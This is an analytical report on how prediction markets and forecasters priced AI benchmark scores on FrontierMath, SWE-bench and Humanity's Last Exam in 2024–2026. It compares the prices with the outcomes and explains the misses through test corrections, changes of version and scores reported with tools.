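Most FrontierMath contracts depended on one of two results. For contracts on 2025 scores, it was that year's best score, 40.7%. For those that ran into 2026, it was largely Epoch AI's correction of the test that June. Traders expected too high a score for much of 2025 and too low a score by late October. Their expectations were too low again in spring 2026 if scores on the corrected test count.

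### Before and after o3

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, no model could solve 2% of the problems. But on 30 November, traders on Manifold gave a 31% chance that a model would score above 85% before 2027.

That price hardly moved after one trader's standing offer to spend M25,000 on YES at 30% disappeared. The offer could have been propping up the price, because NO buyers would have had to spend about M58,000 to push it below 30%, and only about M14,000 had changed hands in the contract's whole history. By 16 December the offer must have lapsed or the trader must have withdrawn it, because the price on Manifold was 29%, with almost no new trading.

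OpenAI announced o3's score of about 25% on 20 December. Around that time Eric Neyman, the trader who asked how new problems would affect the contract, offered M1,000 for NO at 53%, and YES buyers took M182 of it, so the price must have reached 53%, probably within a day or two of the announcement. By 17 September 2025 it had fallen back to 33% on Manifold.

The o3 result also made a bucket market nearly useless. Manifold had designed its first market on the best score of 2025 when the record was 2%, with a top bucket of 30–100%. On 18 January 2025, that bucket was priced at 89%. Traders were right that the score would pass 30%, but the price couldn't show whether they expected 35% or 90%. Manifold opened a replacement with buckets from 0–35% to 65–100%. It preferred replacing markets to starting with 20 narrow buckets, which would have spread the money available for trading too thinly.

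### Contracts on 2025 scores

The table lists these contracts in order of price date. "Too high" means traders overestimated the score or the chance of reaching the threshold.

| Date | Platform | Contract | Price or forecast | Outcome | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 January 2025 | Manifold | Best score, old buckets | 89% on 30–100% | 40.7% | None |
| 12 February 2025 | Manifold | Best score, new buckets, cash prizes | 38% on 65–100% | Closed early at market prices; the score was 40.7% | Too high |
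| 22 February 2025 | Metaculus | Best score | Median of 65.7% | 40.7% | Too high |
| Early 2025 | Manifold | Over 80% | About 35% | NO | Too high |
| 12 July 2025 | Manifold | Top score | Expected score of 55.1% | 40.7% | Too high |
| 29 October 2025 | Manifold | Best score, new buckets, play money | 57% on 0–35% | 40.7% | Too low |
| No dated forecast | Metaculus | Over 85% | – | NO | Unknown |
| No dated price | Polymarket, via Accrue | At least 90% | – | NO | Unknown |

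The replacement bucket market came in two versions, one for mana and one for Sweepcash, a currency that users could exchange for real money. On 12 February 2025, Manifold settled the Sweepcash version at its current prices because the site was shutting down its cash-prize markets. Each share of "65–100%" paid 38% of its full value, and each share of "40–45%", which turned out to be the correct range, paid 12%. A trader who had bought "65–100%" for less than 38% made money even though the forecast proved wrong. Because payouts in this version did not depend on the actual score, its prices are useful only as forecasts made at the time.

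That forecast came from just 14 traders, and the bucket prices imply a median score of about 56%. Ten days later, 15 forecasters on Metaculus had a higher median of 65.7%, and the middle half of their distribution ran from 52% to 78.5%. The actual score was 11 points below the bottom of that range. The median forecast in AI Digest's survey was much closer, at 40%, according to Epoch AI.

The contract on a score above 80% was also expensive around this time. Bayesian, who created several of the FrontierMath markets, was buying YES at 35–36% on Manifold, while another trader offered thousands of mana for NO at 35%. Bayesian was confident partly because of Polymarket's contract on a 90% score. Wrong answer keys made 90% much harder to reach than 80%, so a substantial price for 90% implied an even higher one for 80%. This inference was sound only if Polymarket's traders had priced their contract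 sensibly, and the other trader replied that betting against that contract looked like "free money".

The prices for 2025 were also hard to reconcile with each other. If a score above 80% had a 35% chance and a score of 65% or more had a 38% chance, a score from 65% to 80% had only a 3% chance. Metaculus forecasters put less than a quarter of their probability above 80%, which suggests that the 35% price was too high. The rules explain some of the difference, since AI Digest could reject a system that cost more to run than a human mathematician, while the 80% contract had no such limit.

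By 12 July, traders on Manifold gave a 56% chance that the top score would fall between 40% and 74%. The market accepted any score backed by a rough consensus of experts. Both AI Digest's final figure of 40.7% and the 49% that ChatGPT agent reached over 16 attempts were in that range. But the range was wide, and the expected score displayed on the site was 55.1%, 14 points above AI Digest's figure.

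#### From too high to too low

In February, traders in the Sweepcash version of Manifold's bucket market put 74% on a score of 45% or more and 15% on one below 40%. By 29 October, traders in the play-money version favoured low scores instead. They put 57% on a score below 35% and 16% on 35–40%, or 73% in total below 40%, and only 18% on 45% or more. The correct bucket, 40–45%, was given about 11% in February and 9% in October.

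In February, traders had just seen the record FrontierMath score rise from 2% to 32% in six weeks. The 32% came from OpenAI's own test of o3-mini, and that result also settled Manifold's over-30% contracts. AI Digest, however, used Epoch AI's stricter tests to determine the year's final score. A forecaster who predicted the year's progress exactly but started from 32% would therefore have overestimated the final score.

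The same 32% score probably made traders too pessimistic in October, because no single-attempt score had beaten it in nine months and progress seemed to have stalled. In Epoch AI's own tests, though, the best score had risen from 18.7% for o3 to 29%. Even that trend pointed to only about 33% by the end of the year, still in the lowest bucket, so a 57% price for that bucket was reasonable on this evidence.

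Some evidence also suggested that scores could rise faster. Epoch AI had reported that models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once, so a model could score much higher just by solving those problems more reliably. One trader on Manifold thought this made a score of 70% possible with enough computing power, though another objected that 70% was only an estimated upper bound. Bayesian offered M5,000 for NO at 60%, evidently on the lowest bucket, citing "a vague intuition" that OpenAI would release a model with a large computing budget at the end of the year.

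On 13 November, Epoch AI raised the limit on the number of tokens a model could use on each problem tenfold, a change that had added about four points to GPT-5's score. Among new models, Gemini 3 Pro scored 38%, and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December, scored about 40%. If the larger limit helped these models as much as it helped GPT-5, the year's best score under the old limit would have been about 37%, one bucket lower.

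A score of 40.7% means 118 of 290 problems were solved, and three fewer correct answers would have put the result in the 35–40% bucket. Judging the traders on the whole range from 35% to 45% is therefore fairer. They gave that range a 21% chance in February and a 25% chance in October. Under the market's rules, AI Digest's final figure makes 40–45% the winning bucket, but the payout is unconfirmed.

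The early forecasts look much more accurate when compared with the corrected test. Judging by GPT-5.5 Pro's gain, the year's best score on that test would have been about 68%, which is close to the Metaculus median of 65.7% and within the 65–100% bucket that had the highest price in February. This estimate is rough, and the contracts paid out based on the uncorrected test, so the prices were still too high. But the forecasters may have judged the models' mathematical ability quite well and been wrong mainly about how many answer keys were faulty.

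#### The highest thresholds

The page for Metaculus's question about a FrontierMath score above 85% gave its 293 forecasters some poor information. It listed a recent result of 49% as a reason to forecast higher, but that was almost certainly ChatGPT agent's score over 16 attempts rather than one. It also listed a ban on tools as a reason to forecast lower, although Epoch AI let models run Python code.

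Polymarket's contract on a 90% score attracted about $155,000 of trading, according to Accrue. The best score was 40.7%, so the contract could only settle NO. Early in the year some traders evidently thought its price was far too high, but no dated price is available to show how far off it was.

A mathematics PhD student who used language models every day commented under Manifold's 80% contract that the models still had a long way to go. The student became much more optimistic after systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. No model came within 39 points of the contract's threshold in 2025.

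### Contracts that ran into 2026

Traders also priced very high scores in two other contracts in May 2026. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* was a bucket market on the hardest problems, and Polymarket's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* (2025) renewed the earlier real-money bet. The table applies each contract's rules to the scores published so far, but none of the payouts is confirmed.

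| Date of price | Platform | Contract | Price | Status under the rules | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 July 2025 | Manifold | Over 85% before 2028 | 58% | Condition met in June 2026 | Too low |
| 19 April 2026 | Manifold | Over 80% before 2027 | 45% | Met in June 2026 if version 2 counts | Too low if version 2 counts |
| 19 April 2026 | Manifold | Over 85% before 2027 | 35% | Met in June 2026 if version 2 counts | Too low if version 2 counts |
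| 9 May 2026 | Manifold | Best Tier 4 score of 2026 | 4% on 90% or more | This bucket leads; the deadline is 31 December | Probably too low |
| 13 May 2026 | Polymarket | At least 90% before 2027 | 23% | YES likely; the deadline is 31 December | Probably too low |
| 15 May 2026 | Polymarket | OpenAI model at 60% by 30 June | 66% | Met if Epoch AI listed GPT-5.5 Pro's new score in time | Probably too low |
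| 15 May 2026 | Polymarket | OpenAI model at 70% by 30 June | 25% | Met if Epoch AI listed GPT-5.5 Pro's new score in time | Probably too low |
| 15 May 2026 | Polymarket | Gemini model at 40%, 45%, 50% or 60% by 30 June | 86%, 63%, 62% and 54% | Depends on whether Epoch AI listed a new Gemini score in time | Unclear |

The contract on a model scoring 85% before 2027 had almost the same price in April 2026 as in November 2024, when no model could solve 2% of the problems. Models had improved greatly, but 17 of the original 25 months had passed. The stable price therefore means that progress had been roughly as fast as traders originally expected. The contract on 80% was similarly steady, priced on Manifold at 41% on 29 October 2025, 47% on 24 March 2026 and 45% in April.

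Some of the NO bets in the 85% contract relied on old figures. With about nine months to go, an automated account on Manifold posted that it had checked the latest data and found a best score of about 29%. That was the record from October 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% by spring 2026. The automated accounts probably didn't move the price much, because the bets were small where the comments showed their size, and other traders had YES offers of M1,000 at 30% and M2,000 at 38%.

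Matthew Barnett's contract on a score above 85% before 2028 is the easiest of Manifold's to judge, because its rules have no clause about versions. Claude Fable 5 met the condition with a score of 87% in June 2026, about 18 months before the deadline. In July 2025, 230 traders had bet about M220,000 and given the event a 58% chance, so a YES outcome is only mildly surprising. But traders apparently expected it to take longer, since in September 2025 they gave a score above 85% before 2027 only a 33% chance.

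Some of Manifold's contracts on when AI will reach a given score have too few traders to be useful. On 9 May 2026, one still showed a 4% chance that AI would reach 85% before 2026, more than four months after that had become impossible. Only 11 people had traded in it, and they had evidently stopped updating the prices. Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 95% or higher score* had six traders on 17 April 2025. They gave a 14% chance that AI would first reach 95% in 2026, nearly as high as the 17% chance that it would first reach 85% that year.

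#### Prices after the warning about errors

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned that a third of the FrontierMath problems contained errors, so traders could infer that the maximum score on the old version was about 67%. Two days later, a score of 90% was priced at 23%, which made sense only as a bet on the corrected test.

Traders seem to have underestimated how much the correction would help. GPT-5.5 Pro had solved an estimated 79% of the sound problems, and by the same calculation the 40.7% record from the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 61%. The best score had risen about 18 points in under five months and needed to rise 11 more in the next seven and a half. Given what traders could have known at the time, 23% looks too low, even though the last few points on a test are often the hardest and Epoch AI might have missed some errors.

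The commentary on Polymarket's page described the review as a sign of "potential score revisions downward", but the review raised scores. It also said that traders had 19 months left, although the deadline was 31 December of the same year.

Polymarket's two remaining contracts on OpenAI's models, with thresholds of 60% and 70%, were more clearly mispriced. Reaching even 60% on the old version would have required a model to solve about 90% of the sound problems, so both contracts depended mainly on whether Epoch AI published corrected scores by 30 June. GPT-5.5 Pro's estimated corrected score of 79% was above both thresholds, so the two prices should have been close together. On 15 May they were 66% and 25%, which implied a 41% chance that the best OpenAI score would be between 60% and 70%. Two days later the price of the 60% contract had fallen below 60%, while the price of the 70% contract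 had barely moved.

The prices for Google's models fit the situation better. On Polymarket, they fell only from 63% for the 45% threshold to 54% for the 60% threshold, as expected if a single event could lift Google's score past all four thresholds. That event could have been the correction or the release of a new Gemini model, which some traders expected at Google's developer conference on 19–20 May. But trading was so thin that the pattern may have been an accident. Gemini's best score on the old version was 37–38%, which would become 62–64% if it rose in the same proportion as GPT-5.5 Pro's. An existing Gemini model might therefore have passed all four thresholds, the last one only narrowly, if Epoch AI retested it and listed the result in time.

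### Better models or a corrected test

Epoch AI's correction of the benchmark, released as version 2, raised GPT-5.5 Pro's score from 52.4% to 87.7%. That was enough to pass the 80% and 85% thresholds in the contracts without anyone building a better model after April.

Models had also improved earlier in the year. From the end of 2025 to June 2026, the best score rose by 47 points, from 40.7% on the old version to 87.7% on the new one. There are two ways to divide that rise:

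| Method | Better models | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the models' progress on the old version | 12 points | 35 points |
| Measure the models' progress on the new version | 20 points | 27 points |

The first method uses the two published scores on the old version. The second uses the estimate that the 2025 record would have been about 68% on the new version. The second method attributes more of the rise to better models, because the same improvement adds more points when more problems have correct answers. By either method, the correction accounts for between 58% and 75% of the rise.

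In the Tier 4 bucket market, the highest scores depended on both the correction of the test and better models. On 9 May, traders on Manifold gave the highest price, 30%, to a score of 60–70%, and 4% to a score of 90% or more. Only 29 to 31 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the old version needed no correction, so a model that solved all of those would have scored 60–65%. Without Epoch AI's correction, the traders' favorite bucket would have been about as high as a model could realistically score.

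The correction raised the score of the best Tier 4 system at the time, Google's AI co-mathematician, from 48% to 75.6%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the company's new model had scored 98%. The correction therefore contributed about 28 of the 50 points gained, and better models contributed about 22. The split is approximate because the two scores of Google's system are not strictly comparable. On 12 September, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem still unsolved by AI. Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that it was no longer hard enough to distinguish between the best models.

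A score of 98% would resolve the Tier 4 market to its top bucket if Eli Lifland accepts it in his final ruling. The rule against systems that cost more than human mathematicians is unlikely to matter much, since the hardest problems take specialists several days.

The same score makes YES likely on Polymarket's 90% contract, though its rules refer only to the "FrontierMath Exam" and don't specify which tiers count. If the exam means all 326 private problems, a model needs 294 correct answers. A score of 98% on Tier 4 is about 40 of 41, which leaves 254 needed from the 285 problems in Tiers 1–3. GPT-5.5 Pro had already solved 250 of those. If only Tiers 1–3 count, the target is 257, seven more than GPT-5.5 Pro solved. GPT-6 Astra is much stronger, so it should reach either target.

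Whether traders priced too high or too low is least certain for Manifold's contracts on reaching 80% and 85% before 2027, which traded at 45% and 35% in April. If Bayesian accepts scores on the corrected problems, those prices were too low, because both thresholds were reached within two months. If Bayesian accepts only scores on the uncorrected problems, the prices were far too high, because neither threshold was realistically within reach on that version.

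## SWE-bench contracts: prices and outcomes

As on FrontierMath, traders overestimated how much SWE-bench scores would rise in 2025. In February, they thought the year's best score on SWE-bench Verified was more likely than not to reach 85%, but it was 80.9%. A model passed 90% in April 2026, so the forecasts were wrong mainly about timing. Another problem was that the creators of older contracts wrote them for the original test, which Verified replaced in August 2024.

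### Contracts on the original test

Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench without any assistance, by 2028* let traders bet on a series of score thresholds. It opened when the best score was 1.96%. "Without assistance" meant the model had to find the files to edit, whereas in the assisted category it was told which ones. In March 2024 the startup Cognition announced that its coding agent, Devin, had solved 13.86% of the issues unassisted, which passed the 4% and 8% thresholds. The market's creator first called the result misleading because Cognition had tested only a subset. In the comments on Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench WITH assistance, by 2028*, other traders replied that the subset was a random quarter of the test and that GPT-4's listed score also came from a quarter. The creator planned to settle the two thresholds within days, but months later a trader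 had to ask for the payout.

In April 2025, every Manifold contract still open on unassisted SWE-bench scores, with thresholds from 16% to 95%, traded at 89% or higher. Traders were probably thinking of SWE-bench Verified, because these prices are hard to justify for the original test. The best score on the original was 29.4% at the end of 2024, and OpenAI's reviewers had rejected about two-thirds of the tasks they screened from it.

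Metaculus' *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024) settled at 29.4%. Its 25 forecasters finished with a median of 30.9%. This was a good forecast but an easy one, since they could update it until the last day of the year.

Manifold's traders did worse, even though they were forecasting only three weeks ahead. On 20 September 2024, traders in Manifold's *SOTA on a SWE-bench [Unassisted] in October 2024* put a 70% chance on a score of 35–60% on 11 October and a 26% chance on 15–35%. GPT-4o had already scored 16% in August, and the year-end record was 29.4%, so the lower range was correct on the original SWE-bench. The payout is unconfirmed. Some of the 24 traders may have mistakenly looked at SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and cheaper version on which the best score was about 43% in mid-2024.

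The assisted category was even more confusing. On the same day, traders on Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench assistance, by 2025* put the chance of a score of at least 20% by the end of 2024 at 90%, and the chance of at least 40% at 46%. The best assisted score when the market opened was 4.8%. Under Manifold's *SOTA on a SWE-bench [Assisted] in October 2024*, one trader expected the assisted question to settle the same way as the unassisted one if nobody submitted new assisted results. Another had to explain what "assisted" meant. The outcomes of both markets are unconfirmed.

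The change of test mattered most for Manifold's *Will an AI SWE model score higher than 50% on SWE-bench*, a contract with 16 traders on 2024 scores. After SWE-bench Verified came out, the creator proposed switching the contract to it unless a majority objected. The contract settled NO on 1 January 2025, which was correct for the original test. Under Verified it would have settled YES, because the top score on that leaderboard had reached 62.2% in December. No dated price is available.

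A similar problem affected Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) achieve over 50% resolution rate*, which stood at 65% on 12 July 2025 with 15 traders. Its description specified the original 2,294 SWE-bench problems and OpenAI's first published result. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, but *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* reported the model's score on SWE-bench Verified. The market's outcome is unconfirmed.

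One market creator openly substituted one version of SWE-bench for another. Manifold's *By what factor will the cost for SotA SWE-agents drop* was about how much cheaper it would become to score 43% on SWE-bench Lite. The creator couldn't find a matching result for mid-2025, so they settled the market partly on GPT-5 Nano's cost on what they called the "complete SWE-bench", and admitted that this was more speculative than they would have liked.

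### Forecasts for 2025

The table lists forecasts and prices for SWE-bench Verified by date, with the number of people behind each. The outcome column gives actual scores and dates, which don't mean that the platform has confirmed a payout.

| Date | Platform | Question | People | Price or forecast | Outcome | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2024 | Metaculus | Best score of 2025 | 5 | Median of 79.8% | 80.9% | About right |
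| 12 February 2025 | Manifold, cash prizes | Best score of 2025 | 15 | 58% on 85% or more | Closed early at market prices; the score was 80.9% | Too high |
| 17 February 2025 | Metaculus, Harvard student group | Best score of 2025 | 10 | Median of 94.2% | 80.9% | Too high |
| 22 February 2025 | Metaculus | Date of 75% | 9 | Median of July 2025 | September 2025, lab-reported | Slightly early |
| 22 February 2025 | Metaculus | Date of 90% | 13 | Median of September 2025 | April 2026, lab-reported | Too early |
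| July 2025 | Manifold | 90% by 2026 | – | 50% | Not reached in 2025 | Too high |
| 2025, day unrecorded | Manifold | Top score of 2025 | 17 | 61% on 85% or more | 80.9% | Too high |
| 29 October 2025 | Manifold, play money | Best score of 2025 | 51 | 59% on 75–85% | 80.9% | None |

The two Manifold bucket markets on the best score of 2025 had the same rules and used AI Digest as their source. When Manifold shut down the cash-prize version in February, the buckets "85–90%" and "90–100%" were each priced at 29%, and "75–85%" at 24%. These prices implied a median score of about 86%.

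By 29 October, traders in the play-money version had moved toward the correct bucket. They gave a 59% chance to a score of 75–85%, 31% to 85–90% and 5% to anything higher, for an implied median score of about 83%. The leaderboard's top system was at 78.8% that month, up from 73.2% in May. Reaching 85% by the end of the year would have required more progress in two months than in the previous five, so a 36% chance was still high.

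The largest miss came from Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* (2025), a copy of the question for a student AI safety group at Harvard. The middle half of the group's distribution ran from 90.5% to 96.9%, and the result was almost 10 points below that range. The final estimate on the main Metaculus question, which has the same title, was 81.8%.

Manifold's *Best Lab on SWE-Bench Verified EOY 2025* relied on the companies' own press releases. It settled in Anthropic's favor on 31 January 2026, with a final price of 95%.

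#### When models reached 75% and 90%

GPT-5 nearly settled the question of when a model would reach 75%. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it scored 74.9% on 477 tasks, less than one task short of the threshold. Anthropic reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and *SWE-Bench Progression Timeline* lists the same score.

The date is later by an independent measure. For *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, ran every model with the same simple scaffold, whose only tool is a command line. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. The first models to pass 75% were Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from November 2025 and both at 76.4%. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Opus 4.5, the figure AI Digest accepted. The forecasters' median of July 2025 was two to four months too early, depending on the measure.

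The Metaculus question *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) had a median forecast of September 2025 with 13 forecasters. The median later moved to 7 January 2026, with 15 forecasters, which was still too early. Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 93.9%, according to Steel.dev, which tracks published scores. In April 2026, a co-creator of SWE-bench cited that figure and called the test saturated in the discussion under kmdupree's Hacker News post *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. On Vals AI's scaffold, the first model above 90% was probably Claude Fable 5, which was out by June 2026 and scored 95%.

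### Why forecasts for 2025 were too high

Forecasters in early 2025 had just seen SWE-bench scores rise steeply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% in October 2024, the leaderboard's best score reached 62.2% in December, and OpenAI announced 71.7% for o3 the same month. At that pace, a model would have reached 100% by about March. But the scores came from different setups, and AI Digest later excluded o3's score because it was pass@5.

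Progress then slowed sharply. The 80.9% at the end of the year was only 9 points above o3's announced score. There were early signs of this on the leaderboard. A trader on Manifold pointed out that the top score had risen by only 2.4 points in three months.

The remaining tasks were also harder. On Vals AI's scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 88% of the tasks that would take an engineer less than 15 minutes, 75% of those that would take 15 minutes to an hour, and 40% of those that would take one to four hours. Forecasters who extrapolated from the easy tasks would therefore have expected scores that were too high.

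In AI Digest's survey, where the median forecast was 88%, some participants gave another reason for high forecasts. They expected companies to tune their models for the test, which Anthropic often put first in its announcements. Epoch AI thought this expectation was broadly correct and was puzzled that scores didn't get closer to 90%. Tuning can't explain why the scores fell short, because if companies did tune their models, the 80.9% score already included the benefit.

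The third explanation, that faulty tasks held scores down, can't account for a score as low as 80.9%. In June 2025, Epoch AI examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard systems had solved, and judged 14 of them invalid. It estimated from this that about 6% of all tasks were faulty. If no model could pass those tasks, the maximum score would be about 94%, so the best model of 2025 must have failed many sound tasks as well. Estimating the share of faulty tasks was still a sensible way to price the top bucket. A trader on Manifold argued that the best score would probably exceed 90% if about 3% of the tasks were wrong, and would probably fall short of 90% if 7% were.

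Epoch AI also found that the models it had run had, between them, solved 87% of the problems at least once. For the survey's median forecast to be right, a single system would have had to solve more problems than all those models had together. Forecasters couldn't have known this in early 2025. The 87% may also understate what the models could do, since scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026.

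Later scores are further evidence against a hard ceiling. Claude Opus 5 reached 97% on Vals AI's scaffold, failing only 15 of the 500 tasks. If even 5% of the tasks (25) were faulty, it would have passed at least 10 of the faulty ones. It may have memorized some of the public fixes, or Epoch AI may have overestimated the number of faulty tasks.

The steep rise is the best of the three explanations because it accounts for both the size of the miss and how soon a model nearly reached the forecast score. The Harvard group's forecast of 94.2% was badly wrong for 2025, but Claude Mythos came within a point of it just over three months after the deadline.

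### Contracts that ran into 2026

After a slow 2025, traders underestimated how soon a model would reach 95%. On 13 December 2025, traders in Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* priced 2026 at 41% and 2027 at 23%. By 9 May 2026, after the Mythos result, 2026 had risen to 82%. The table shows this market alongside others that ran past 2025. None of the payouts is confirmed.

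| Date of price | Contract on Manifold | Traders | Price | Status | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 90% by 2027 | – | 69% | Met in April 2026 if Verified counts | Too low if Verified counts |
| 13 December 2025 | First year at 95% | 5 | 41% on 2026 | Met by 1 September 2026 | Too low |
| 9 May 2026 | First year at 95% | 8 | 82% on 2026 | Met by 1 September 2026 | Slightly too low |
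| 9 May 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 above 85% | 18 | 61% | Open until 31 December | Unclear |
| 9 May 2026 | Top SWE-bench Pro score on 1 January 2027 | 15 | 83% on 80% or more | Open | Possibly too high |

The rules of the 95% market accept the official leaderboard "or another credible source" and set no limit on computing power, so Vals AI's results should be enough. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI listed seven models at 95% or more, from three American companies and two Chinese ones. Claude Opus 5 was first with 97%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4%. Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new models because so many do well on it.

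These markets had only five to eight traders, so their prices are weak evidence of what people expected. But the 82% price suggests that traders didn't treat Epoch AI's error estimate as a firm limit on scores, because a 95% score would then have been at or above that limit.

Manifold's *Will Claude Sonnet 5 exceed 85% on SWE-bench verified* carries a different risk, that the benchmark will be renamed or significantly updated. On 23 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting Verified scores, the creator ruled that a high score on such a version would not count. In March, an automated account bought YES at 36%, stating that Sonnet 5 was already at 82.1%, and put the risk from such a change at 10–15%. Vals AI measured Sonnet 5 at 79.6%. The contract doesn't specify a source for the score, so a result above 85% from Anthropic or from someone with a better scaffold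 could still settle it YES.

#### The move to SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, it recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. Pro's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The tasks are longer than Verified's and involve edits to several files. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, found that models scored far lower on Pro than on Verified.

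Manifold already had contracts on SWE-bench Pro by then. One of them, *Top SWE-Bench Pro score by Jan 1, 2027*, settles according to Scale AI's public leaderboard, where the best score in October 2025 was 43.6%. On 9 May 2026, traders put the chance of a top score of 90–100% at 44% and of 80–89% at 39%. One trader had commented that such prices made no sense because GPT-5.4 had improved on GPT-5.2 by only about 2 points in three months.

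That trader underestimated the models but may still win the bet. Morph, which sells coding tools, reported on 14 September 2026 that the highest score published by a developer was 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5. The best score on Scale AI's public leaderboard was 61.5%, but several leading models weren't listed. If Scale AI adds no higher score by 1 January, the winning bucket will be 60–69%, which was priced at 3% in May.

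SWE-bench Pro may not last long as a replacement either. Hanks reports in *SWE-bench Pro* (2026) that OpenAI audited the public tasks and withdrew its recommendation. Developers can also use newer coding tests, including DeepSWE and ProgramBench (described in *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*), but no contracts on either are known.

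## Humanity's Last Exam contracts: prices and outcomes

The choice of resolution source mattered more for Humanity's Last Exam than for the other two tests. Most contracts used Scale AI's leaderboard, which excludes tools such as web search, according to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*. Developers often announced much higher scores achieved with tools. Traders overestimated the best score of 2025 by either measure. In spring 2026, some models already had reported scores above a contract's threshold, but Scale AI hadn't listed a score that high.

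### Scores with and without tools

Scale AI gives each model all 2,500 public questions and uses OpenAI's o3-mini to compare the answers with the key. It doesn't report scores on its private questions, so they don't affect settlement. Before finalizing the exam in April 2025, Scale AI looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with a search tool, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online.

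Tools still make a large difference. The table compares scores on Scale AI's leaderboard with scores reported elsewhere.

| Model | Scale AI's leaderboard | Reported elsewhere | Thresholds that would settle differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 45.8% | 40% and 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 44.4% | 45% |
| Best GPT model, May 2026 | 44.3% (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 57.2% (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 45%, 50% and 55% |

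The 45.8% comes from *Benchmark Update* (2026), an automated digest, and the 57.2% from the tracker LLM Stats. Both scores almost certainly involved tools. A single model's score can vary widely with the setup. The directory There's An AI For That lists Meta's Muse Spark at 42.8%, while LLM Stats lists it at 58.4%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception, because Scale AI measured a higher score than the 44.4% Google reported. A contract with a 45% threshold would resolve YES on Scale AI's score and NO on Google's. The gap is 2 points, about the same as Scale AI's stated margin of error.

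Some developers also report scores on the text questions alone. According to Scale AI, 14% of the questions, or about 350, include a diagram or figure. A model that got 50% of the text questions and 30% of the image questions right would score 47.2% on the full exam, so it would reach a 50% threshold only if the image questions didn't count.

By early 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web, had scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, according to Manifold's *Will AI achieve 85% or higher on the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark* (2025). Scale AI's leaderboard didn't show a score above 25% until about August. A contract on 25% could therefore have paid out roughly half a year earlier if it had accepted scores achieved with tools.

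### Contracts on 2025 scores

Manifold's ladder and bucket market both covered the best score of 2025 on the full exam. The ladder accepted Scale AI's leaderboard "or other credible sources", while the bucket market allowed other sources only if the leaderboard was out of date. The table gives their prices and implied median scores.

| Date | Market on Manifold | Price | Implied median score |
|---|---|---|---|
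| 24 May 2025 | Bucket market | 22% on 30–40% | 44% |
| 25 May 2025 | Ladder | 55% on above 50% | 53% |
| 1 August 2025 | Bucket market | 13% on 30–40% | 53% |
| 6 December 2025 | Ladder | 11% on above 50% | Below 50% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the best score of 2025 on Scale AI's leaderboard, at 37.5%. The ladder's three highest thresholds should therefore have resolved NO, and the 30–40% range should have won the bucket market, but the final payouts are unconfirmed.

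The two Manifold markets disagreed in May. The five ranges from 50% upward were priced at 37% in total, and a day later the ladder price implied a 55% chance of a score above 50%. If both prices were available at the same time, a trader could have bought those five ranges and NO on the ladder contract for 82 in total. The pair would have paid 100 if both markets settled on the same score, other than exactly 50%. The difference in accepted sources could explain part of the gap, since the ladder's rules were more open to counting a score achieved with tools. But both markets were small, with 66 traders in one and 55 in the other.

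By August, traders in the bucket market had moved away from the correct range, giving a 79% chance to a score of 40% or more, up from 58% in May. The most likely reason is that xAI reported 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy on 9 July. The rules named Scale AI's leaderboard, where the top score was still only 25.3% on 7 August. Traders who started from 44.4% would have thought 50% was close, but the leaderboard's top score had to roughly double to reach it.

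One trader had asked whether models with tools or web search were eligible. Another replied that an AI with tools is still an AI, and a third asked whether that would include live chat with human experts. The creator, Bayesian, had already noticed that they were building a sizable position in the market and changed the rules to rely on a consensus of reliable sources or moderators. This removed a conflict of interest, but the new rules didn't mention tools. Whether tools were allowed could have changed the winner, because the scores of Grok 4 Heavy and Gemini 3 Pro with tools would fall in the 40–50% range.

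The choice of source mattered less for the ladder. Neither score passed 50%, so the contract at that threshold would have settled NO with either source. The price had fallen to 11% by 6 December, when the top score on Scale AI's leaderboard was still 12.5 points short with 25 days left.

The 5% price for a score above 75% is harder to explain, since a model would have needed twice the leading score. With less than a month to go, traders' reluctance to tie up money until settlement is a weak explanation. Manifold's page also displayed an expected score of −16%, apparently because the calculation went wrong once the two lowest thresholds were no longer included.

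### Gemini 3 in January 2026

Polymarket offered contracts on whether Gemini 3 would reach various scores on Scale AI's leaderboard by 31 January 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had already met the 35% threshold. On 16 January, the 40% contract cost 12.5 cents. According to Struct, that contract attracted 1,052 traders and $510,000 of trading in total, compared with $94,000 for the 45% contract.

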